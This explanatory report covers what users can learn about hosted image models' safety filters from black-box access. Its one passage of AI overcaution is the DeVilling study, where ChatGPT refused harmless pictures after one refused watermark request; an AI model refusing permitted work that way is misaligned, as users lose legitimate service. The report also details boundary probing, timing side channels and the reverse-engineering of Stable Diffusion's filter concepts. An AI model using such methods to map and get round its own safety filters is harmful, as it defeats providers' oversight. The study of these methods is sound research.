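# Black-box access to hosted image models: what users and providers can learn from inputs and outputs

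## How a hosted image model works and what its interface returns

A hosted image model is an AI system that makes or edits pictures and runs on its provider's servers. People use it through a website, a chat assistant or a programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. They type a description, called a prompt, or upload a picture, and receive an image or a refusal. The provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), its code, and the filters that block or alter requests and images under the provider's content rules. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the German company Black Forest Labs all offer image models this way.

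Each exchange still reveals some information about the system behind it. A refusal is evidence of a rule, and an image carries traces of the model that produced it and of that model's training data. Providers monitor incoming requests and try to distinguish ordinary use from probing. How much either side can learn depends first on what the service returns in a single query, meaning one request and its response.

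Security researchers distinguish three levels of access. A person with black-box access can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the weights, code or intermediate results. White-box access is full access to the weights and internal computations, which the provider has, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. Grey-box access is black-box access plus some inside information, such as the time that one stage took. Ordinary customers often have more than black-box access. According to its developer guide as of 2 December 2026, OpenAI offers up to three partial images while a picture is being generated and, through one of its two image interfaces, the prompt as rewritten by its software.

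### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a developer asks for a poster of a lighthouse. The stages below show how a typical service handles the request, though other providers may order them differently. Most details about the filters come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a safety document released with the model.

The service first checks the request's key, which identifies the customer, and the account's remaining credit and rate of requests. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a reseller of many companies' models, documented a separate status number for each failure: 401 for a missing or invalid key, 402 for insufficient credits, and 429 for too many requests. The user learns whether the check succeeded and, if not, roughly why. The provider sees which account sent the request and, in some cases, which of the developer's own customers it came from. OpenAI recommends,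 but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" for each end user, a stable code computed from a username or email address.

The request then goes through a text filter, where OpenAI uses a language model to check it against its policies. OpenAI refuses any request that this check classifies as a violation before it reaches the image model. A separate monitor, trained to reason about text and pictures together, then examines everything that enters the image tool, including uploaded pictures. The two checks look much alike to a user, who sees only whether the request continues or stops. Only the provider knows which check stopped a request and the internal score or reasoning behind the result.

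Many services also use prompt rewriting, in which a language model revises the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves open who wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt gives the scarf to the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and specifies a warm style. With the right interface, a developer can read the rewritten prompt, but not the instructions that the language model followed. OpenAI's monitor checks what enters the image tool, so it presumably checks the rewritten prompt, and a refusal at that point could be due to words that the user never typed.

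Generation is the longest stage. OpenAI warns that a complex prompt may take up to two minutes. During that time, the user can measure the elapsed time and see any partial images. The provider can also see the random starting values, the model's internal activity and the load on its machines. Some intermediate products stay on the server. When a user asks for a vector drawing (a file of editable lines and shapes), OpenAI's service first makes an ordinary reference picture and derives the drawing from it, but returns only the drawing. When a user marks part of a picture for editing, the service sends the model additional instructions, which the guide mentions but doesn't quote.

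An image filter then checks the result. In OpenAI's pipeline, the monitor that examined the inputs also examines the final picture, and the user never sees a picture that fails. OpenAI tested the whole pipeline on prompts designed to produce rule-breaking images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in that release, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless image, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in a rule-breaking image that would have reached the user. Blocks made up 89.1% of outcomes for sexual content but 9.2% in the political category. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the figures do not represent everyday traffic. Someone who tried to map the rules by counting refusals would miss most of these outcomes, because about three quarters of the prompts produced a harmless picture instead of a refusal. OpenAI does not say how many of those pictures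 were harmless because the prompt was rewritten, because of the model's training, or because the prompt was milder than its writer intended.

A picture that passes receives provenance marks, which record that it came from an AI system. OpenAI uses two marks, C2PA metadata and SynthID. C2PA metadata is a record attached to the file in an industry-standard format, which users can read with suitable software. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself, so finding it requires a detector.

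Finally, the provider delivers the picture. OpenAI and Microsoft send it in base64, a way of writing a binary file as plain text. As of June 2026, Black Forest Labs first returns a request number and an address, which the customer's program checks repeatedly until the result is ready. The customer keeps the picture and the accompanying fields, and the provider can keep a record of the whole exchange.

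### Diffusion, autoregression and embeddings

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, software mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε to get x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the last versions are almost pure noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the service starts from fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time, with the prompt in place of the caption. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. The service generates the initial noise from a random number called the seed, which is one reason the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

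An autoregressive image model generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence. An encoder turns pictures into tokens, each representing a small piece of visual information, and the model learns the probability of each token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these probabilities: p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt). To generate a picture, the model samples one token after another, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. OpenAI bills its images by the output token. Its earlier models, now shut down, used 272 tokens for a low-quality square picture and 4,160 for a high-quality one. This billing is consistent with an autoregressive design but does not prove one, since a company can bill by the token for any kind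 of model.

Both kinds of system need some way to connect words with pictures. A common one is the embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a text or an image so that items with similar content get similar lists. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for text and one for images, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity of the N true matches and lowered that of the N² − N mismatches. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Later encoders such as Google's SigLIP keep the same two-part design. A filter can use embeddings to block any picture whose list is too similar to that of a forbidden concept. An outsider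 can use them to measure how alike two generated pictures are, without access to the model that made them.

### Decisions, scores and whole images

A filter of this kind computes a number and compares it with a threshold. The threshold sets the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the filter accepts from those it refuses. Some services offer a decision interface, which returns only the outcome, accepted or refused. Others offer a score interface, which also returns the number or a rounded version of it. A user who changes one word in a prompt can see from the score whether the change brought the request nearer to refusal. The decision alone usually stays the same after such a change, so the user learns very little from it.

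Some interfaces for image models can return scores. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, as of May 2026, describes an option for developers who use Imagen, one of Google's image model families, to request rounded scores on a list of safety attributes for both the input and the output. By contrast, OpenAI writes that its error details come "without exposing internal classifier labels or scores".

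If a service offers several levels of filter strictness, a request that passes at a loose level but fails at a strict one shows roughly how severely the filter rates it. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (updated in June 2026) describes such a setting, with values from 0, the strictest, to 5. If the six values were thresholds on a single hidden score, they would divide requests into seven bands. The company does not say that the setting works this way, and where the filter judges the finished picture, the same request could fall into different bands because pictures vary by chance.

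The information returned can be measured in bits. A yes-or-no decision carries at most 1 bit. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to one decimal place, has eleven possible values, so it carries at most about 3.5 bits. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, takes up about 25 million bits before compression. The largest image OpenAI permits, at 8,294,400 pixels, takes up about 199 million. A generator therefore returns far more information per query than a classifier, which only sorts its inputs into categories. The price is also low. One worked example in OpenAI's guide uses 824 output tokens, which cost about 2.5 US cents.

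These totals are loose upper bounds. Most of the raw data is redundant because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and much of the rest reflects the random seed and the user's own prompt. What remains can reveal a great deal, but mainly about the generator: its style, its tendencies and perhaps its training images. A delivered image reveals little about the filter's rules beyond the fact that they allowed this request and this result.

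### What current services return

The table compares four providers' documentation and shows how much their practices vary. The main source for Microsoft is *Azure OpenAI image generation models*, which covers OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The main source for Google is Google Cloud's safety page for its Gemini image models. Each column gives the date of the documentation, and a cell that draws on another page has its own date. A dash means that the cited documentation describes no such feature, but one may exist elsewhere.

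| | OpenAI, 2 December 2026 | Google Cloud, Gemini image models, 16 April 2026 | Microsoft, Azure, 25 April 2026 | Black Forest Labs, 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Image in base64; token counts | Image in the model's reply | Timestamp; image in base64 | Request number and polling address (Black Forest Labs, 3 June 2026), then status "Ready" |
| Prompt refused | `moderation_blocked`, with optional stage `input` | A blocked reason in the prompt feedback, or a refusal in words from the model | `contentFilter`, with a general failure message | "Request Moderated" |
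| Image refused | `moderation_blocked`, with optional stage `output` | `IMAGE_SAFETY`, `IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT` or similar | `contentFilter`, with a message that names the generated image | "Content Moderated" |
| Named categories | Optional and coarse, such as harassment or violence | 13 categories behind 23 numeric codes | – | – |
| Severity scores | Withheld | – (rounded scores for Imagen: Google Cloud, 25 May 2026) | – | – |
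| Rewritten prompt | Yes, through the Responses API | – | – | – |
| Adjustable setting | `auto` or `low` | Configurable filters | Severity levels in the general Azure filter (Microsoft, 29 June 2025) | 0 to 5, default 2 |

All four tell the developer, at least in some cases, whether the prompt or the picture caused the refusal. Microsoft returns the same error code in both cases and distinguishes them only by the wording of one sentence. OpenAI includes a third value, `unknown`, for the rare blocks whose origin is hard to determine.

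Google's numeric codes are the most detailed. Sexual content, for instance, has one code for a refused prompt and two for a refused image, which suggests more than one check on the output. A code can also show that the accompanying message is wrong. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports an error after requesting what looks like a harmless portrait of a man with a very common name. According to the message, the service had filtered out all the images, but the support code is the one Google Cloud lists for a photorealistic celebrity in the prompt. If the code had the same meaning at the time, the name may have triggered the filter.

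When Google's model itself declines a request, it normally returns a sentence of text, and the response has the finish reason `STOP` with no safety code. A program that counts refusals by looking only for safety codes would miss these.

An older refusal contained much more information. *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?* (CodeKidz, 2024), posted in September 2024, shows an error from DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image model, on Azure. The error included the rewritten prompt and a severity grade for each of four categories: hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. All four grades were "safe", yet the service had blocked the request, so either a check outside these categories had blocked it or the system had malfunctioned. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, and the sample image errors in its April 2026 documentation contain only a code and a message.

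### One model through several interfaces

The same image model can return different information depending on how a person reaches it. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Images 2.6 models on 4 November 2026 in ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and the API. A ChatGPT user who asks for a picture gets a picture or a written explanation, while a developer using the API gets the fields in the table, including a request number, an error code and perhaps a category.

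Developers can also make filtering less restrictive, using a setting that the chat product does not offer in the same form. OpenAI added this setting when it brought gpt-image-1, a model it has since shut down, to the API, and described the safeguards as the same ones that ChatGPT used. The API's interfaces also differ in how they handle prompts. The guide describes automatic rewriting only for the Responses API, where a language model receives the request and calls the image model as a tool, while the Image API takes the prompt directly. OpenAI's *Images*, the technical reference as of May 2026, lists the rewritten prompt as an optional field of a returned image.

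Much of this detail reaches developers but not end users. OpenAI advises companies that build on its API to show end users a generic main message and to use the stage and category only for logs, support and light hints. Two apps that use the same model may therefore give their users very different amounts of evidence.

The interfaces may also differ in what they allow. In *API Issue*, an August 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API, even at the less restrictive setting, refused gpt-image-2 requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. The developer suspected either stricter moderation or worse pictures from the model. Prompt rewriting could also explain the difference, because ChatGPT's language model may send the image model a different text. This one report appears to be unverified, but it is a reason not to treat a refusal in one product as proof of a rule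 in the other.

Platforms that offer another company's model can add their own filters or pass on less information about errors. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that it combines OpenAI's safeguards for gpt-image-2 with its own filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, so a refusal on Azure may come from a filter that OpenAI does not run. OpenRouter, a reseller, uses the same status code, 400, for a badly formed request, a setting that the model does not accept, and an input that the provider's moderation has blocked, so customers cannot tell from the code alone which of these occurred.

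## What refusals reveal about a filter

When a service refuses a request without giving a reason, a tester can only compare refused requests with accepted ones. The tester starts with several hypotheses about the filter's rules and uses statistical inference to update how likely each one is after every answer. Boundary probing applies this method to a series of related requests to find where the filter's decision changes. The number of requests needed depends mainly on how much the tester learns from each answer and on whether the filter treats the same request the same way every time.

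### The information in one answer

Information theory measures an answer by how uncertain it was beforehand. If a tester expects a refusal with probability p, the answer carries, on average,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. Mathematicians call this quantity the binary entropy. It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to 0 when the tester already knows what the answer will be.

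Suppose a service refuses 2% of a tester's requests. A refusal gives the tester log₂(1/0.02) = 5.64 bits of information, and an acceptance gives 0.03 bits. The average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits per request, so the tester needs about seven such requests to learn as much as from one that was equally likely to be refused or accepted.

A category code adds information only when the service refuses. If the 23 codes that Google Cloud uses for its Gemini image models were all equally likely, each refusal's code would add log₂ 23 ≈ 4.5 bits. This would raise the average information per query from 0.14 to 0.23 bits at a refusal rate of 2%, and from 1 to about 3.3 bits at a rate of 50%.

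Scores are more useful because they can also accompany accepted requests. On request, Google Cloud returns Imagen's rounded scores for inputs and outputs that pass the filter, which are the cases where a tester learns least from the decision alone. The scores cover separate attributes, such as weapons, health and politics, so one response can show how a request rates on several subjects.

OpenAI withholds the scores of its image filters, but it offers developers a free moderation model that returns scores for both text and images. A tester could use those scores as a rough substitute, though the language model and the monitor that check image requests may judge the same request differently from the moderation model.

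*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) measured how much richer answers can reduce the number of queries needed to copy small image classifiers. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 1,000 queries with ordinary answers, but only 10 when each response included a gradient, which shows how the output would change with each pixel. For a set of small colour photographs, the numbers were 10,000 with ordinary answers and 100 with gradients. Hosted image services do not normally return gradients, so the comparison shows only how strongly the number of queries can depend on the form of the answer.

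### Locating a fixed boundary

Suppose a filter refuses any uploaded picture whose share of red pixels exceeds a fixed threshold, and a tester who can make pictures with any share of red wants to find that threshold. A picture that is half red shows whether the threshold is above or below 50%. Each later picture tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, and the answer cuts that interval in half. After k answers the interval is 1/2ᵏ wide, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten answers locate the threshold to about one part in 1,000.

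The method is efficient because each answer carries a full bit. If the tester instead sent pictures with randomly chosen shares of red, most would fall far from the threshold and reveal almost nothing, so narrowing the threshold down to one part in 1,000 would take about 2,000 pictures. With the faster method, however, the service refuses about half of the requests, and a provider may notice so many flagged queries from one account.

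Most filters use more than one measurement. In the simplest case, a filter turns each item into a list of d numbers, x, multiplies each by a weight, and refuses the item if the sum w·x exceeds a threshold. The decision boundary is then linear, meaning a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent of a plane in more. The tester has to estimate the boundary's direction as well as its position. Describing the direction to a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits per dimension, or d · log₂(1/ε) in total. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so any method needs at least roughly that many answers.

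Learning theory shows that a good method comes close to this minimum. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) covers linear boundaries that pass through the origin, with inputs from well-behaved distributions such as the normal distribution. A learner who concentrates queries near the current estimate of the boundary needs on the order of d · log(1/ε) of them, where ε is the share of inputs that the final estimate gets wrong. A learner who receives random examples needs on the order of d/ε. For d = 768 and ε = 0.001, that is about 7,700 queries compared with 768,000 random examples, before constant factors. If each answer carried 0.14 bits, as in the example of a 2% refusal rate, 7,700 bits would take at least 54,000 answers.

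Lowd and Meek (2005) had already proved a related result in *Adversarial Learning*, with spam filters in mind. They assumed that the tester has one accepted and one refused example and can vary every feature continuously. The number of queries needed for each weight then grows only logarithmically with the desired precision and the ratio between the weights. If the weights do not differ too widely, the total is again of the order of d · log(1/ε).

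Curved boundaries can be far harder to map. According to *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with d for convex boundaries in general, meaning those that enclose a region without dents. Finding one accepted item close to a refused one can take far fewer queries, since it does not require mapping the whole boundary. A filter may therefore be easy to get past even if reconstructing it fully would take many queries.

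### Why prompts fit the theory badly

These results assume that the tester can change an input gradually in any direction. Prompts can't be changed this way because they consist of words, and no prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Lowd and Meek found that this makes a large difference even for linear filters. When features are either present or absent, just deciding whether a given feature can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method is efficient in every case.

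They also tested this in practice by training two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulating a spammer who could change words and see only whether each message got through. The spammer had to find an accepted message with as few changes as possible, which did not require learning the whole filter. With a list of 23,000 words, successful runs took a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians ranged from about 9,000 to 25,000. In 16.3% of the runs against the first filter and 27.6% against the second, the spammer never found a single change that affected the decision. The filters date from 2005 and the algorithm was not designed to save queries, so these results are a poor guide to how many queries it would take to probe a current service. They do show that a problem with discrete features can take far more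 queries than a search that needs only ten answers.

Lowd and Meek's spammer also had an advantage over the user of an image service, because some of the spam filters' features were easy to guess. The nearly 290,000 features included the 23,000 English words on the spammer's longest list, and Lowd and Meek explicitly left aside how to find out what features a classifier uses. A filter based on embeddings first runs the prompt through an encoder that the user cannot see, and changing one word can alter all the numbers in the embedding by unknown amounts. The theory might require a query at a certain point in embedding space, but the user doesn't know which prompt, if any, would produce it. If the service rewrites prompts, the user does not fully control even the text that reaches the encoder.

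A filter may not have a fixed space of this kind. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* described safety classifiers as the first check on a request. By September, OpenAI was using a language model for this check. Such a model processes the request as a whole, so the same word may count against one prompt and in favour of another. There is no reason to expect a flat boundary, or to expect each added word to move a prompt steadily closer to refusal.

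Uploaded pictures fit the theory somewhat better, because each colour value has 256 levels and the tester can adjust it in small steps. But a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million colour values, each a separate dimension, so d · log₂(1/ε) comes to about 31 million queries for a precision of one part in 1,000. At one query per second, that would take about a year, and the estimate assumes a linear boundary.

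Testers can learn more from a modest number of queries by comparing pairs of requests that differ in one respect. If a service consistently accepts one and refuses the other, the difference matters in that context, though it may not matter elsewhere. The comparison doesn't show what the filter calculates, but it can give testers good evidence of a rule, or of unequal treatment, even if they know nothing about the encoder.

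### Filters that give different answers to the same request

Many filters appear random to users. A filter that checks the finished picture checks a different picture each time the seed changes. Prompt rewriting can also vary, and a language model can classify the same text differently from one run to the next.

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the filter on Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released in 2022. When the prompt asked for a harmless photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 pictures, each generated with a different seed. It blocked none when Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" replaced Trump in the prompt. A tester who had sent the Trump request only once would have had a roughly even chance of concluding that the service allowed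 it.

Repeating a request gives an estimate of its refusal rate. The estimate needs a confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the results. For 8 refusals in 15 tries, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 79%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 repeats.

An unbroken run of acceptances does not prove that a filter never refuses the request. If the true refusal rate is r and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals in 40 tries is (1 − r)⁴⁰. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

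r = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088

The data are therefore consistent with a refusal rate of up to 8.8%. A filter that refused 5% of such requests would still produce 40 acceptances in a row about 13% of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the tester would need about 370 acceptances in a row.

Randomness also disrupts interval halving, because one misleading answer can send the search into the wrong half. Repeating each query solves this problem but multiplies the number of queries. Some of each answer's entropy also comes from the randomness rather than the position of the threshold. If the filter gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about that position. If it refuses half of all requests purely by chance, each answer has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about the threshold.

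A provider could randomise its filter to hinder probing. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises theoretical work by Vorobeychik and Li, who showed that if a classifier is efficient to learn, it is also efficient to reverse engineer. For random classifiers, the attacker's success depends on how the defender randomises. But random errors will make the filter refuse some harmless requests or let through some that it should block.

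### Several filters in a row

Most services use more than one filter, and a request has to pass all of them. If the first filter accepts a share a₁ of some kind of request, and the second accepts a share a₂ of whatever reaches it, the user sees an overall acceptance rate of a₁ × a₂. Rates of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, whichever filter has which rate. More queries would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate the two factors.

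Knowing which filter refused each request can distinguish the two arrangements. Out of 1,000 requests, the first arrangement produces 100 refusals at the first filter and 180 at the second, while the other produces 200 and 80. Users can count refusals at each filter if the error messages distinguish a refused prompt from a refused picture, and response times sometimes help too.

The second rate applies only to requests that pass the first filter, and these may differ from the rest. OpenAI's April 2026 system card reports a test on 3,112 images generated from prompts designed to break its rules. An automatic grader judged that 685 of the images violated them. The prompt checks would have caught 529 of these 685 (77.2%), and the image checks 598 (87.3%). If the two had missed images independently, about 20 would have escaped both. In fact 27 did, because the image checks missed 17.3% of the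 violating images that got past the prompt checks, compared with 12.7% of all violating images. An outsider who examined every delivered image could have counted the 27, but could not have worked out from them how much each layer contributed.

OpenAI also tested a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it makes the picture. The combined filters caught 87.5% of the violating images in this mode, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. However, the system also produced fewer violating images, 6.7% of all images instead of 22.0%. The share of all images that broke the rules and got past both layers was therefore almost the same, 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in standard mode. Judged only by the harmful images that got through, the two modes would have seemed about equally safe, although the filters blocked a much smaller share of all images in thinking mode.

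In a chat product, the language model that talks to the user can also refuse requests. OpenAI (2025) measured the effect for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025, using a test set built from outside testers' conversations. The filters alone refused 5.9% of the requests that OpenAI's rules allowed. Including the chat model's own refusals raised the figure to 14.4%, so more than half of the mistaken refusals appeared only with the chat model. A user who tried to infer the filter's rules from the product's mistaken refusals would often have been studying the chat model instead.

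### Refusals that depend on the conversation

The calculations above assume that a service judges each request separately, but an experiment with ChatGPT suggests that this can be badly wrong. For *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 40 conversations by hand in its web interface on 14 November 2025, when the product identified itself as GPT-5.1.

DeVilling began thirty conversations by uploading a watermarked photograph of a property for sale. He asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark text, and it refused. He then asked for a new picture of the room that did not copy the original, and it refused again. Next, he made four unrelated requests for pictures and one for a short computer program, always in the same order. The ten control conversations contained only these five requests.

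| Request | Refusals after the watermark request | Refusals in control conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Modern kitchen | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Bedroom | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern | 28 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Coffee cup | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| All four pictures | 116 of 120 | 0 of 40 |
| Computer program | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

ChatGPT refused all four pictures in 26 of the 30 conversations and three of the four in each of the rest. Temporary limits on the number of images interrupted 16 conversations, but ChatGPT still refused 47 of 48 further attempts after the limits had cleared. A tester who looked only at these conversations might have concluded that the service prohibited pictures of coffee cups.

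DeVilling's statistical test treats the 120 requests as independent, but once ChatGPT has refused a kitchen request, it is very likely to refuse the bedroom request in the same conversation. The second refusal therefore adds little evidence, and it is safer to count conversations. All 30 conversations with the watermark request contained refusals, and none of the 10 controls did. If the watermark request had made no difference, the probability of a split this extreme would have been about one in 850 million. The main result therefore holds, but the control result is less precise than reported. The 8.8% upper limit applies to 40 independent requests. For 0 of 10 conversations, the limit is about 31%, so refusals could still occur in a fair number of ordinary conversations.

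The 30 conversations included an uploaded photograph, a request to alter it and two refusals, while the controls included none of these. Without a third group that began with a harmless upload, the experiment can't show whether the refusals or something else about the opening caused the effect.

The evidence about timing is weaker. DeVilling reports that the refusal rate stayed about the same for up to ten minutes and takes this as a sign of a simple on-off state. He divides the 120 attempts into three periods, with 39, 51 and 27 refusals. These add up to 117, although the main result is 116. Elsewhere he reports three successful pictures instead of four, so the periods may come from an earlier count. According to a note, he did not systematically record times for the first 20 conversations, yet the three periods include attempts from all 30. The extra refusal hardly affects the main comparison,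 but with only three or four successes and incomplete timing records, the data cannot establish whether the effect fades.

DeVilling offers two explanations. The software may set a flag after the first refusal and then block every image request until the conversation ends, or a language model or filter may process the earlier photograph and refusals with each new request and be influenced by them. He argues that a flag would block every request, whereas a model reacting to its context would sometimes allow one, as happened four times. But either mechanism could produce 116 refusals in 120 attempts, since a flag might only make a random filter stricter, and a language model might refuse almost every time. The successful computer programs are also consistent with both explanations, because a flag could apply only to the image tool, and a language model could treat only further pictures as risky.

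In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to the earlier requests. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the conversation without access to the filter's internal state. DeVilling suggests further experiments that use the API to vary the length and content of the preceding conversation. These could show which parts of the conversation affect refusals, though the provider's own records would show this more directly.

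Even the identity of the image model is uncertain. DeVilling writes that the web interface used DALL·E, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) had introduced 4o image generation as the successor to the DALL·E 3 series eight months earlier. The study covers one product on one day, and OpenAI has since released the Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 models, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT still behaves this way. But it gives testers a reason to begin a new conversation for each request and to treat answers from the same conversation as related.

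### A filter with public code

Rando and colleagues could read the code of the 2022 Stable Diffusion filter, which users of a hosted service cannot do. This makes it possible to compare what the filter's refusals reveal with what its code shows.

The filter used CLIP to turn each finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers, then calculated the embedding's cosine similarity to 17 stored embeddings, each representing a forbidden concept. Each concept had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeded its concept's threshold, the filter replaced the picture with a black square. If the picture was close enough to any of three other stored embeddings, all 17 thresholds dropped by 0.01, which made the filter stricter.

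Each of the 17 comparisons amounts to a linear boundary once the embeddings are scaled to the same length. Locating all 17 boundaries to one part in 1,000 would take about 130,000 answers, by the estimate of d · log₂(1/ε). Even that many would be enough only if the tester could choose the embeddings freely, whereas a user of Stable Diffusion could choose only the prompt, and the resulting picture was partly random.

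The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran CLIP's text encoder on long lists of words and looked for identical embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. A little-known list published elsewhere later confirmed that the method had worked. All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and the three that made the filter stricter referred to children. None concerned violence, and the filter did not stop the violent images the researchers requested. It also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to block, including about half of the images from one test prompt.

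Refusals alone could have revealed the gap in coverage. If the filter had blocked most of 40 requests for sexual pictures but none of 40 requests for violent ones, a tester would have had strong evidence that it treated the two subjects differently. That result would still have been consistent with a refusal rate of up to 8.8% for violent pictures, whereas the code shows that the filter had no rule against violence.

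The researchers could also detect the unequal treatment of public figures from refusals, by changing only the name in the prompt. They needed the embeddings to find the cause, which was that CLIP placed the pictures of Trump close to a concept for sexual material. Refusals also left it unclear whether the filter checked the prompt or the picture. Results varied with the seed, which suggested a check on the picture, but a prompt filter with random answers could have produced the same pattern.

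In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes a refusal that revealed little about its cause. A harmless request for a picture of dolphins produced a black square. The program calculated a separate score for every concept but reported only, in its standard message, that it might have detected unsuitable content. Boykis could conclude from the published analysis that the picture's embedding had probably come too close to one of the sexual concepts, but could not tell which one.

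Users could hardly have worked out the number of concepts, their thresholds or the adjustment of 0.01 from refusals. Several of the 17 concepts are near-synonyms, so a picture close to one of them tends to be close to others. A filter with 12 or 25 concepts might have made almost the same decisions. Users also could not have identified the words without the stored embeddings, because many different lists could have led the filter to block the same pictures.

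It is easier to find out what some current services' filters block than it was with Stable Diffusion's black squares. Google Cloud lists one code for violence in a prompt and another for violence in a picture. A single refusal with either code is direct evidence that the filter has a category for violence, while a refusal of the same request without a code could be due to some other rule.

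## Response times, error messages and rewritten prompts as evidence about filters

When a service refuses a request without giving a code, the response time can still indicate when the filter runs. A service that checks prompts against a list of forbidden words can refuse one in a fraction of a second, but a service that checks finished pictures has to make the picture first. Response time is therefore a side channel, a source of information other than the intended output. Error messages and rewritten prompts can show more about where and how a service filters requests.

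Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, used response times, error messages and rewritten prompts to study DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, two of OpenAI's earlier image models. Their findings about these models are now historical. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed both from its API on 12 May 2026. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the last way to use DALL·E inside ChatGPT would close on 30 August 2026. The reasoning still applies to any service that runs its checks one after another.

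### How delay locates a filter

Suppose stage i of a service takes time sᵢ, and the request and reply spend time n on the network. If stage k refuses the request, the user waits

T_k = n + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k.

Every stage adds time, so refusals from later filters take longer. For example, a service might have 0.1 seconds of network time and run, in order, a word list (0.01 seconds), prompt rewriting (3 seconds), a text classifier (0.3 seconds), image generation (9 seconds) and an image classifier (0.5 seconds). The word list would refuse a prompt after 0.11 seconds, the text classifier after 3.41 and the image classifier after 12.91.

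Early refusals are stronger evidence than late ones about whether a filter checked the text or the picture. If a service always needs at least eight seconds to make a picture, a refusal after one second cannot depend on a finished picture. A refusal after 13 seconds may come from an image classifier, but it could also come from a text check that was slow, waited in a queue, or ran alongside image generation and returned its result only at the end.

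Delays also vary for reasons unrelated to filters. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), a study of services that pass requests on to language models, notes that load, routing, the model and the network all affect response times, so a difference is hard to attribute to one cause. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) measured how much faster language models answered when part of the prompt was already in a cache of earlier work. The difference disappeared as the number of requests per second rose, because waiting time outweighed everything else. Testers therefore need to repeat requests and alternate the ones they are comparing, so that a busy period affects both alike.

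### The word list in DALL·E 2

Villa and colleagues chose 25 terms that DALL·E 2 refused, including the names of political leaders, and made a slightly altered version of each. They alternated between each original and its altered version, repeated the requests five times, and took the median response time for each term. DALL·E 2 refused the originals within 0.25 seconds. It also refused all the altered versions, but took more than 0.25 seconds to do so, and those times varied much more.

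Every original was therefore faster than its altered version. If the alteration had made no difference, the chance of this happening in all 25 pairs would have been about one in 34 million (1 in 2²⁵). The paper gives the total number of requests as 100, although 25 pairs with five requests for each version would make 250. The statistical test compares 50 medians, which fits 25 pairs, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the result.

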